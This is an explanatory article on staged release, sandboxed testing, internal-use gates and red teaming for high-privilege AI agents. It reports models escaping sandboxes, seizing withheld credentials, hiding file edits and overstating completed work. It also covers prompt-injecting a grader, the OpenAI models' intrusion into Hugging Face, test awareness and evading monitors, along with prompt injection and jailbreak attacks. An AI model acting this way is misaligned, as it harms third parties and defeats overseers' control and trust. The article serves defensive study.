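# Staged release and red-team timelines for high-privilege AI systems

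## High-privilege AI systems and staged release

Staged release means putting a new AI system into use in steps, starting with a small group under tight limits and ending with the general public. Developers of language models have used it, on and off, since 2019. It matters most for high-privilege AI systems, which can act on valuable or sensitive things such as accounts, files, code, money and networks, and so can do damage before anyone reads their output. Most of these systems are agents, which are AI models that use tools to take a series of actions in pursuit of a task. A typical release begins in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the system's actions away from real accounts and data. It continues with use by the developer's own staff, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail or cause harm), early access for a limited number of outsiders, and trials inside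 organisations. It ends at general availability, when any customer may use the system.

### What makes a system high-privilege

The danger a system poses depends on what it can access, what it can do without human approval, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) includes all three among the risk factors in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written for organisations that deploy agents.

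IMDA classifies tools by reach, distinguishing those that work only inside a sandbox, those that open an organisation's internal systems, and those that open external services. In each case, permission to read is weaker than permission to write. Agents that operate a whole computer by scrolling, clicking and typing fit this scheme badly, since they can go almost anywhere their user can without a tool built for each service. Agents also differ in how much they may do without asking. A human may approve every action, approve only significant ones such as payments, or watch and audit the record afterwards. IMDA illustrates reversibility by contrasting an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them after an error, with one that emails people outside the organisation.

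An AI assistant might be able to read and send its user's mail, edit the user's files, run commands on the user's computer and make payments. Reading mail changes nothing, but it exposes the assistant to text from strangers and gives it access to every secret in the mailbox. An edited file can be restored if there is a backup. A command can do anything from listing a folder to erasing it. Sent messages and completed payments usually cannot be reversed. With the same underlying model, this assistant is a modest risk if it drafts replies and waits for the user's approval, and a serious one if it sends messages, makes payments and deletes files while the user is asleep.

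Some firms already sort actions along these lines. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, scored every type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, now go through without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval first. The last 10%, the top tier, includes security changes and production deployments.

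Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often its customers' agents take high-stakes actions. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. These figures are uncertain because Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls and the company could not see everything its customers' software did.

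Users also become less likely to approve each action individually as they gain experience. Among newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, rising to more than 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so they had not stopped paying attention. But a developer who tests an assistant only with step-by-step approval is testing a configuration that many users will abandon.

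Cyber security agencies recommend stricter limits. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and its international partners advise organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Deploying the assistant with the mailbox and the payment card would go against this advice.

### Four kinds of failure

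Misuse by users is the most familiar problem. Someone with a legitimate account might tell the assistant to send fraudulent mail or probe another company's network. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. In Anthropic's sample, the riskiest group of actions was planting code that steals access keys, disguised as an ordinary software feature, although Anthropic suspects many of these cases were tests.

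In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the agent against its user. For example, a stranger could send the user a message that includes a line telling the agent to forward the latest bank statement. Google and several Singaporean government bodies tried a version of this on an agent designed to safety-test other companies' chatbots. They built a malicious chatbot that put harmful instructions in its replies, and IMDA reports that the agent sometimes followed instructions to visit arbitrary web addresses. Vulnerability to these attacks is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that make the system do what the attacker wants. Bengio and colleagues compared developers' own figures for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, with ten tries per attack,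 and found that the rate was falling but still relatively high.

An AI system can take reckless or unauthorised actions without an attacker. IMDA separates erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date, from unauthorised ones, such as skipping an approval that company policy requires. Commenting on an incident in August 2026, ASD (2026) warned of specification gaming, in which an agent reaches its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent. For example, an assistant asked to clear an inbox might delete everything in it. ASD lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the causes. Milder cases are easy to miss. When the Singapore testers had an agent fill in applications for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application did not call for. Its written reasoning showed that it sometimes treated those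 details as relevant or assumed it had to share everything it had.

An assistant may start doing things nobody asked for after a developer swaps in a newer model, rewords the standing instructions or adds a tool. Earlier test results then apply only to the old version. IMDA warns that small modifications can cascade as a system grows more complex. It suggests a light review for a reworded prompt and possibly a full governance review for a new model or a change in autonomy. A release schedule therefore has to cover the period after general availability as well as the months before it.

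### Stages, gates and the four things a developer can vary

A stage is a period in which a fixed group may use the system with fixed privileges and fixed monitoring. A gate is a decision, based on stated criteria, about whether the system moves to the next stage. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends go/no-go decisions before major stages of development or deployment, each with an updated check of the risks. A schedule that widens access on a set date, whatever the testers have found, delays wider access but does not include a gate, because the answer cannot be "no".

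Between stages, a developer can change who has access, which privileges are on, how closely staff monitor use, and how fast they can withdraw access. The assistant might start with fifty employees and permission to read and draft. The developer could then allow it to send, and later to make payments under a low limit with a human approving each one. It helps to change these settings separately. If the developer triples the number of users and turns on payments in the same week, either change could be the cause of a jump in complaints.

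Official advice is similar. ASD (2026) tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally, and IMDA suggests controlling which users, tools and systems a rollout includes. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, controlled all three when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. It limited the agents to its own employees, barred connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (a standard way of linking agents to tools), and kept the agents off critical systems. During that phase, its staff built the central logging needed for the next, wider phase.

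How quickly a developer can withdraw a model depends on where it runs. According to Toh and Jain (2026) in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a developer that hosts the system on its own servers can still monitor use, slow it down, revoke access, patch the system or retire it after release. Hosting also allows a rollback, which means withdrawing a released version and restoring the previous one. Once people have downloaded the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the developer loses all these options for those copies. Even instant withdrawal can't undo an irreversible action that has already harmed someone, though it can prevent harm to others.

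### Releasing a model and releasing a product

A model and a product built on it go through separate releases, often by different companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Only four had published safety evaluations specific to the agent. The other makers may have run such tests without publishing them, since the index relies on public information and the few corrections that companies sent in. Still, a customer who wants to know how a product behaves with access to a mailbox and a payment card will usually find results only for the underlying model.

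The two releases can also happen at different times. A model may be generally available while an assistant built on it is still in a limited trial. More awkwardly, an assistant that passed every gate a year ago may suddenly be given a new model. *Beyond Release* (2025) also separates release (whether a component is available, and to whom) from access, which includes the resources and usability that people need to do anything with it. An interface for programmers and a button on a phone can expose the same model to very different groups of people.

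### From GPT-2 to systems that act

Staged release took shape with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs but had no privileges. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model). The company released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, nine months after the announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's account of the process.

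OpenAI worried that people would use the model's text for fake news, email impersonation and automated abuse on social media. Between releases it monitored online forums and arranged for four research institutions to study the model. Researchers at Cornell, for instance, studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation. The company found people discussing misuse but almost no one acting on it, and acknowledged that state-level groups would be hard to observe. Meanwhile, outsiders were rebuilding the model, and one group of students published a similar one, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy, because motivated people could replicate the results. The staging was also crude. Research partners aside, each step gave a larger model to everyone at once and could not be reversed.

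For the successor, GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and let approved users in through a web page and a programming interface (API). Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described this as an early example of a general approach in which the developer controls how users interact with the system. The approach combines use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, with modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or copying the system to get around the use controls.

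Shevlane argues that withholding pieces of information cannot replace structured access, because users end up knowing either too little to use a model or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last piece of code that produces text, but people could find substitutes online. Developers can also revoke access later, which they cannot do with information. Shevlane answers the objection that structured access centralises power in AI companies by saying that other bodies could make the decisions about access, or governments could regulate them.

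*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the release options on a scale with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open releases make outside audits and community research easier but make risk harder to control. Staging can also fail. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman found no standard length for a stage, but did find that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

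Most of this work responded to fears about what people would do with a model's text, and later its images. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. This weakens user vetting, one of the main protections in structured access, because someone who writes a prompt injection never needs an account. It also makes autonomy itself a reason for caution. Toh and Jain would place a system that works for extended periods with authority over external actions closer to their most restricted tier, even if its raw capability alone would not put it there.

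### Two starting points

Few people on either side of the debate over staged release expect pre-release tests to find every problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

One side concludes that real use should begin where few people can get hurt and the developer can cut access quickly. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues this for video generators because beta tests and hosted access let developers watch real users and fix problems before publishing weights they cannot take back.

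Critics of staged release reply that a small, hand-picked group will miss much of what the public would find in a week, and that delay leaves a few companies with the benefits and the power to decide who gets them. Solaiman takes both concerns seriously and notes that systems built with fewer perspectives are more likely to work badly for some groups. Toh and Jain oppose downloadable weights for the most capable systems, but they count independent auditing and less dependence on a few providers among the benefits of openness.

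## Sandboxed testing and restricted internal use

### How the stage works

Developers can start testing a model before they finish training it, using snapshots, which are versions of the model saved during training. Testing an early snapshot leaves more time to fix problems, but further training may change the behaviour that the testers measured. Developers also choose which safeguards to leave on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's tests and known risks, describes this stage in unusual detail. Anthropic took most of its results from the final snapshot with safeguards on, but it also analysed a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

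The snapshot then runs in a sandbox. OpenAI describes its sandboxes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation. The people and records in a sandbox are often invented. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, a second AI model plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour. In one scenario, Mythos Preview worked as an assistant at a fictional credit union, and a simulated customer asked it to add a beneficiary to their accounts.

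Some of the tasks are ordinary, and others give the model an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic has more than 100 coding tasks that it grades partly on whether the agent avoids destructive or irreversible actions. It also sets unsolvable coding problems to see whether the model cheats. It runs these once with no special instructions and once with an explicit warning against cheating.

Each run leaves a transcript, a record of the model's messages and actions that usually includes its written reasoning. There are far too many transcripts for people to read them all. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand from training and had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarise them and score them for surprising behaviour. Several researchers then reviewed the summaries and found, for example, that the model had tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training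 episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, each time to download data that made its task easier. Experts also read hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves over the course of the assessment.

After sandboxed testing, staff start using the system for their own work, with real code and real internal systems. Anthropic used to place few restrictions on this. Employees could use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, including in coding tools that let an agent act without approval at every step.

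### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic for the first time kept a new model, Mythos Preview, out of Claude Code and its other agentic tools for 24 hours while a small group tested it. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be much more capable than its predecessors, and the company worried that a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, could do damage from inside Anthropic's own systems. Staff from the alignment, security, and interpretability teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.

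Some of the checks tested for bad intentions. The reviewers ran a larger version of the automated audit and a variant in which they suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys. Other checks tested for abilities that would make bad intentions hard to detect: evading monitoring, doing badly on purpose in tests of dangerous capabilities, and working through a problem without writing anything down.

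In the check closest to real use, the reviewers replayed to the model a week of prompts that Anthropic's staff had sent to coding agents, and monitoring software examined what it did. The reviewers also went through the model's recent behaviour in training.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But the snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, and in difficult mathematics it knowingly submitted wrong proofs. Based on all these results, the team recommended proceeding. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block, and staff got access to the first version on February 24.

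### What the review missed

The most worrying behaviour appeared only in the monitored internal use that followed, when Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. While preparing code-related material for another employee, it published the material on the open internet. It searched for login credentials that staff had deliberately not given it, and in several cases it got them. Once, it found a way to edit files without permission and made sure the changes would not appear in the files' history.

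Another serious incident happened in a behavioural test of a version that staff were already using. A simulated user told the model to escape from its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the tasks its users had set, by unacceptable means, and had no hidden goal of its own. Its monitoring software went through the records afterwards and estimated how often each kind of behaviour occurred. Most of the cases came from earlier versions of the model. (A completion is a single response.)

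| Behaviour in internal use | Measured frequency |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish the user's task | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Under 0.0002% of completions |
| Putting confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% of completions |
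| Trying a prompt injection on an AI judge that was grading its work | Fewer than 10 cases |
| Clear attempts at a cover-up | Under one in a million Claude Code transcripts |

These rates are low, but an agent with access to a whole company's systems produces many completions. At a rate of 0.01%, a million completions would include a hundred attempted workarounds.

In a retrospective, Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested the model hard enough in long sessions of independent work, and it gave three reasons. First, the automated auditor cannot easily simulate very long sessions, and the worst behaviour is so rare that finding it takes many transcripts. Second, limiting access to a small group reduced the variety of situations the model encountered. Third, with only 24 hours available, the reviewers concentrated on the most blatant failures.

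A longer review would have helped with the last of these and produced more transcripts. It would have added much less variety, because the same few testers would have kept thinking of the same kinds of task. Variety comes from having more users. When Anthropic lifted the block, it gave many more employees access to the model and, at the same time, let them use it in tools where it could act on its own. They came to trust it, and often gave it wider permissions and less supervision than earlier models had received. An intermediate step, with many users but human approval for consequential actions, would probably have supplied much of the variety at lower risk.

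Still, the internal stage served its purpose, because monitoring found the problems while the only users were employees and a few outside pilot partners, who reported no serious incidents of their own. In response, Anthropic changed the training several times and added technical barriers against leaks of confidential information. By April 7, six weeks after internal use began, it could report no clear cover-ups by the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

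*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar sequence at OpenAI, involving a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. In one case, OpenAI had it work on a public benchmark and told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's rules called for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The incident did little harm, but OpenAI could not undo it.

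OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because steps that are each acceptable can add up to something no one would approve. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company acknowledges that replays are imperfect evidence, since it cannot recreate the original situation exactly and the model may not behave the same way twice. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

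### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, Anthropic found evidence that the model had considered that it might be in a test. Most of these transcripts showed no sign of this in the model's written output.

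The rate of test awareness depends on whether one counts turns or whole investigations. In the audit, the model showed awareness of a test in 7.6% of its turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Most complete investigations contained some awareness, but that may be partly because some ended with an open discussion of the test. Anthropic also examined 465 transcripts of staff using Claude Code and found signs of awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since ordinary coding is less dramatic than most audit scenarios, and Anthropic notes that false suspicions of a test could be more common in real work with higher stakes.

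Awareness of being tested was especially common when an agent had a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation, faced being shut down, or came across something unethical or dangerous during a routine task. This is a problem for developers testing high-privilege systems, because they most need reliable results in those situations.

Anthropic also tested whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. In an earlier version of the model, researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test and ran the audit again. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly through cooperation with human misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Even with these patterns suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without suppression. Test awareness seems to have made the results look somewhat better than they should have, but not to account for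 most of the improvement.

Newer models show the same tendency. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, like Claude Opus 4.8, had significant rates of test awareness and of reasoning about grading, which it did not always put into words. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests openly much more often than earlier models did, and its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, although Anthropic had seen only modest effects on its behaviour. If models keep getting better at recognising tests, a laboratory test that finds no problems will be weaker evidence with each generation, and developers will depend more on what they see in monitored internal use.

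### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their environment during a test of hacking ability and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI (2026) had switched off protections that it applies to its public products. On the usual view of staged release, the research model was at the safest stage because no outsider could use it.

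The models carried on even though they knew about the test. OpenAI found that in many cases they did so because they were trying to satisfy a scoring rule that OpenAI's version of the test did not apply.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating with other agents through an unauthorised channel, and agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced it to agents using the same channel, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a formal security incident on July 5. Staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. The leaders handling the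 response did not know about the agents' channel or understand what it meant.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI then took about a week to recognise the attackers as its own models. The attack peaked between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 started the investigation that led to the agents. OpenAI connected them to Hugging Face on July 20, the same day it published its account of the long-running model and the benefits of limited, monitored deployment. It disclosed its responsibility on July 21.

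OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used this software on many of its main training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. This estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, which did not happen on June 27. The company also found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software can reduce the models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

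Two independent organisations, the model evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research, analysed the incident at OpenAI's request. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, but OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13. The warning in May, the decision on June 27 and the slow recognition in July fall outside those dates. As a result, the public account of the decisions that matter most for release practice comes mainly from OpenAI.

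### The pause and the new rules

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, and the release of its next model, Astra, was delayed. OpenAI encrypted the research model and stopped researchers from using it.

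The company also rebuilt its test environments, removing shared services that might be vulnerable and cutting back permanent access rights. It designed the new network controls so that breaking into one component would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

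The rule about alerts is the more important change. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Now, for the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system may take up to 30 minutes to issue an alert, so a model could still act for about an hour before being paused, which is a long time for software. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. It has also written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

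OpenAI also turned the incident into a new test. It took the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and added tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went after those targets in 56% of tests, and that Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the trap would also have scored zero.

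Other developers had similar problems. Axios reported that in the weeks after the disclosure, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures.

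Regulators became involved within weeks. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, October 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It is unclear how far the law applies, and some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research and that this kind of testing counts as research.

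### Why internal use needs its own gate

Once a model has tools and a route to real systems, research and release differ little in practice, however the law treats them. Internal use is a release to a small group, and it can harm many people outside that group. Hugging Face had to contain an intrusion by a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. At Anthropic, a model that had just passed a safety review shut down employees' jobs and published their work.

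It therefore needs a gate. Tests that give a model tools need one too, since OpenAI's models did their damage before they reached any ordinary user. Restarting after a failure also needs one. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July, it in effect decided they were safe to run, but the people responsible lacked the most important evidence.

The main objection is that gates slow down the work that finds problems. Anthropic would have learned much less about Mythos Preview if it had limited the model to a few testers, and OpenAI's stricter rules caused delays and used computing power. These are good reasons to give many employees access fairly early, but weaker reasons to give the model broad privileges on the same day or to run it anywhere without monitoring.

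Models with tightly restricted privileges still need monitoring. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked the access it needed for a task, or when a fault blocked the task. Anthropic again found rare cases during internal use of the later Claude Mythos 5.1, in which the model worked around safety checks or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

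## What independent red teams do and find

An independent red team comes from outside the developer. Its members may work for a government institute, a non-profit evaluator or a contracted firm, or compete for prizes as members of the public. Outsiders try things that employees haven't thought of, and they usually have less at stake in the launch date. How much they find depends heavily on what the developer shows them and which version of the system they receive.

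### From scope to retest

An engagement starts with the two sides agreeing on its scope, which covers the product the team will attack, the privileges it will have, and the kinds of harm it will look for. The scope rests on a threat model, a description of who might attack the system, what they can reach and what they want. For an assistant with access to a mailbox and a payment card, the attacker might be a stranger who can email the user and wants a bank statement, or a paying customer who wants help with fraud. Testers may also assume there is no attacker and look for damage the assistant does during an ordinary task. The two sides also need to define success as something testers can count, such as how often the agent sent the statement to a stranger, because "behaved badly" is too vague to measure.

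The developer then grants access. Testers given the finished product work with the same system a customer or criminal would, including its filters and approval steps. If an attack fails, though, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack. A version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. The model's written reasoning can show that it noticed an attack, or that it nearly complied. Logs show actions that never appeared in the conversation, and testers can use them to check whether the developer's monitoring would have caught those actions.

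Testing only the model isn't enough to evaluate an agent. Irene Solaiman, now chief policy officer at Hugging Face, made this point at a conference in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Such tests may miss the effect of the harness, the software that connects the model to tools, and a better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The harness usually also controls the agent's permissions and when it must ask for approval. Solaiman added that testing complete agents is still expensive and the methods are immature.

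During the attack period, testers usually explore widely at first, then concentrate on whatever looks promising. They record each success in enough detail for the developer to reproduce it. They should record failures too, since a count of successes means little without the number of attempts. Their report ranks the findings by how much harm each could do. The developer might then retrain the model, add a filter, remove a permission or require human approval for an action.

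In the last step, the retest, the testers try the original attack and variations of it on the fixed version, and check that the fix has not made it worse at ordinary tasks. Developers can keep using the attack in later tests. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a process in which staff reproduce, assess and fix each newly discovered jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules), and then add it to the company's regular tests.

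A red team that never sees the final version has tested a different system, since the model, its tools and its approval rules can all change before release. If a team spends a month attacking an assistant that can only draft emails, and the developer lets it send them just before launch, the team has learned almost nothing about the most dangerous thing the product can do. A team that reports a flaw but never receives the repaired version cannot tell whether the flaw is gone.

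### Government testing of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a system that could operate a remote web browser, run code with limited network access, and draw on outside sources such as a user's Google Drive. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), worked with OpenAI on the agent's security that year.

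The most serious finding was a pair of flaws that CAISI's researchers discovered in the agent. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first believed that existing protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The researchers then combined the flaws with a known method of hijacking AI systems and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. An attacker who did this could impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

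This is good evidence for bringing in outsiders, because the researchers found the flaws and then showed that OpenAI's engineers had underestimated them. The attack combined the flaws with a weakness of the AI model, so a conventional security firm might have underestimated the flaws too, and a team that tested only the model would have missed them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says the center's evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems led to concrete security improvements.

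Between May and August 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards that stop ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon. The agent launched midway through that period. VentureBeat reports that UK AISI had unprecedented access to the agent's internal reasoning, and that red teams found seven universal exploits, which are attacks that work across many requests.

OpenAI recruited 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. Of the 110 attacks they submitted, 16 (about 15%) exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. That rate does not predict how often ordinary users would get dangerous help, because the testers were experts trying to cause a failure. The findings were useful mainly because they gave engineers specific problems to fix before launch.

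VentureBeat also cites a score of 95% for the released agent on a test of whether it ignores irrelevant instructions on web pages. That score and the 50% takeover rate can both be right, because a standard test uses attacks prepared in advance, while the researchers built theirs around this product's weaknesses.

### Who does the testing

Government institutes can examine risks that matter to the state, and they do not depend on developers for income. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says its team aims to inform governments about AI risks and help developers make their systems more secure. But the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to enter voluntary agreements. A developer that dislikes the terms can therefore refuse or offer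 less access.

Specialist evaluators include METR, a non-profit, and Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive people. They often study what a model might do on its own initiative. METR also reviews whether a company's evidence supports its claims about risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk that agents used inside those companies would operate outside their developers' control.

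Contracted firms can supply particular expertise on the developer's schedule. Anthropic's evaluators, for instance, include the consulting company Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. The weakness of a commercial contract is that the developer chooses the scope and decides whether to hire the firm again.

Open competitions and bug bounties attract far more people but usually give them less access. A competition runs for a fixed period, often on simulated systems. In a bug bounty, a company pays anyone who reports a qualifying flaw, and can keep the offer open after launch. Security researchers also investigate released products without being invited. The Hacker News reports that one security firm, Zenity Labs, found a flaw in OpenAI's Agent Builder, a tool for creating agents. An employee who clicked one malicious link could unknowingly create an agent that had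 the employee's access, followed the attacker's instructions and no longer asked for approval. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by June 8, 2026. The flaw was in the product around the model, so testing the model alone would not have found it.

### Automated red teaming

Developers increasingly use AI models as attackers. Typically, one model writes an attack, the target responds, and a grader decides whether the attack succeeded. Reinforcement learning improves the attacking model over time. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using this method on an agent that clicks and types inside the user's browser, so the company could fix weaknesses before criminals exploited them.

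OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours for automated red teaming of GPT-5.6, equivalent to running a thousand A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for about a month. The company searched for universal jailbreaks to find general weaknesses rather than only test a fixed list of known attacks. It says automation covered far more attack patterns than people could have and shortened the time between finding a weakness and addressing it.

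OpenAI also used outside human experts, and planned to keep using them during the limited preview that began in June 2026. It wanted creative people who would try to misuse the model in ways its automated systems might miss. An automated attacker can only pursue what its grader scores as success, but a person can notice an unexpected kind of harm, or ask whether a minor software bug becomes serious once an agent is involved, as happened with ChatGPT agent. People can also judge whether a technically successful attack would matter in practice.

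The 700,000 hours are hard to interpret because the announcement does not give the number of jailbreaks found or how much harder the last one was to find than the first. The search also covered only ways to defeat the safeguards, so it could not show what the model would do without them. Within three weeks of the announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face intrusion with its production safeguards switched off. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that no evaluation can represent every product configuration, multi-step attack or real workflow.

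### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

The largest public test of agents at the time ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI, UK AISI and other institutions, describes its design and results. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from eight developers, including some unreleased models. They competed for $171,800 in prizes, awarded for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first to break a model.

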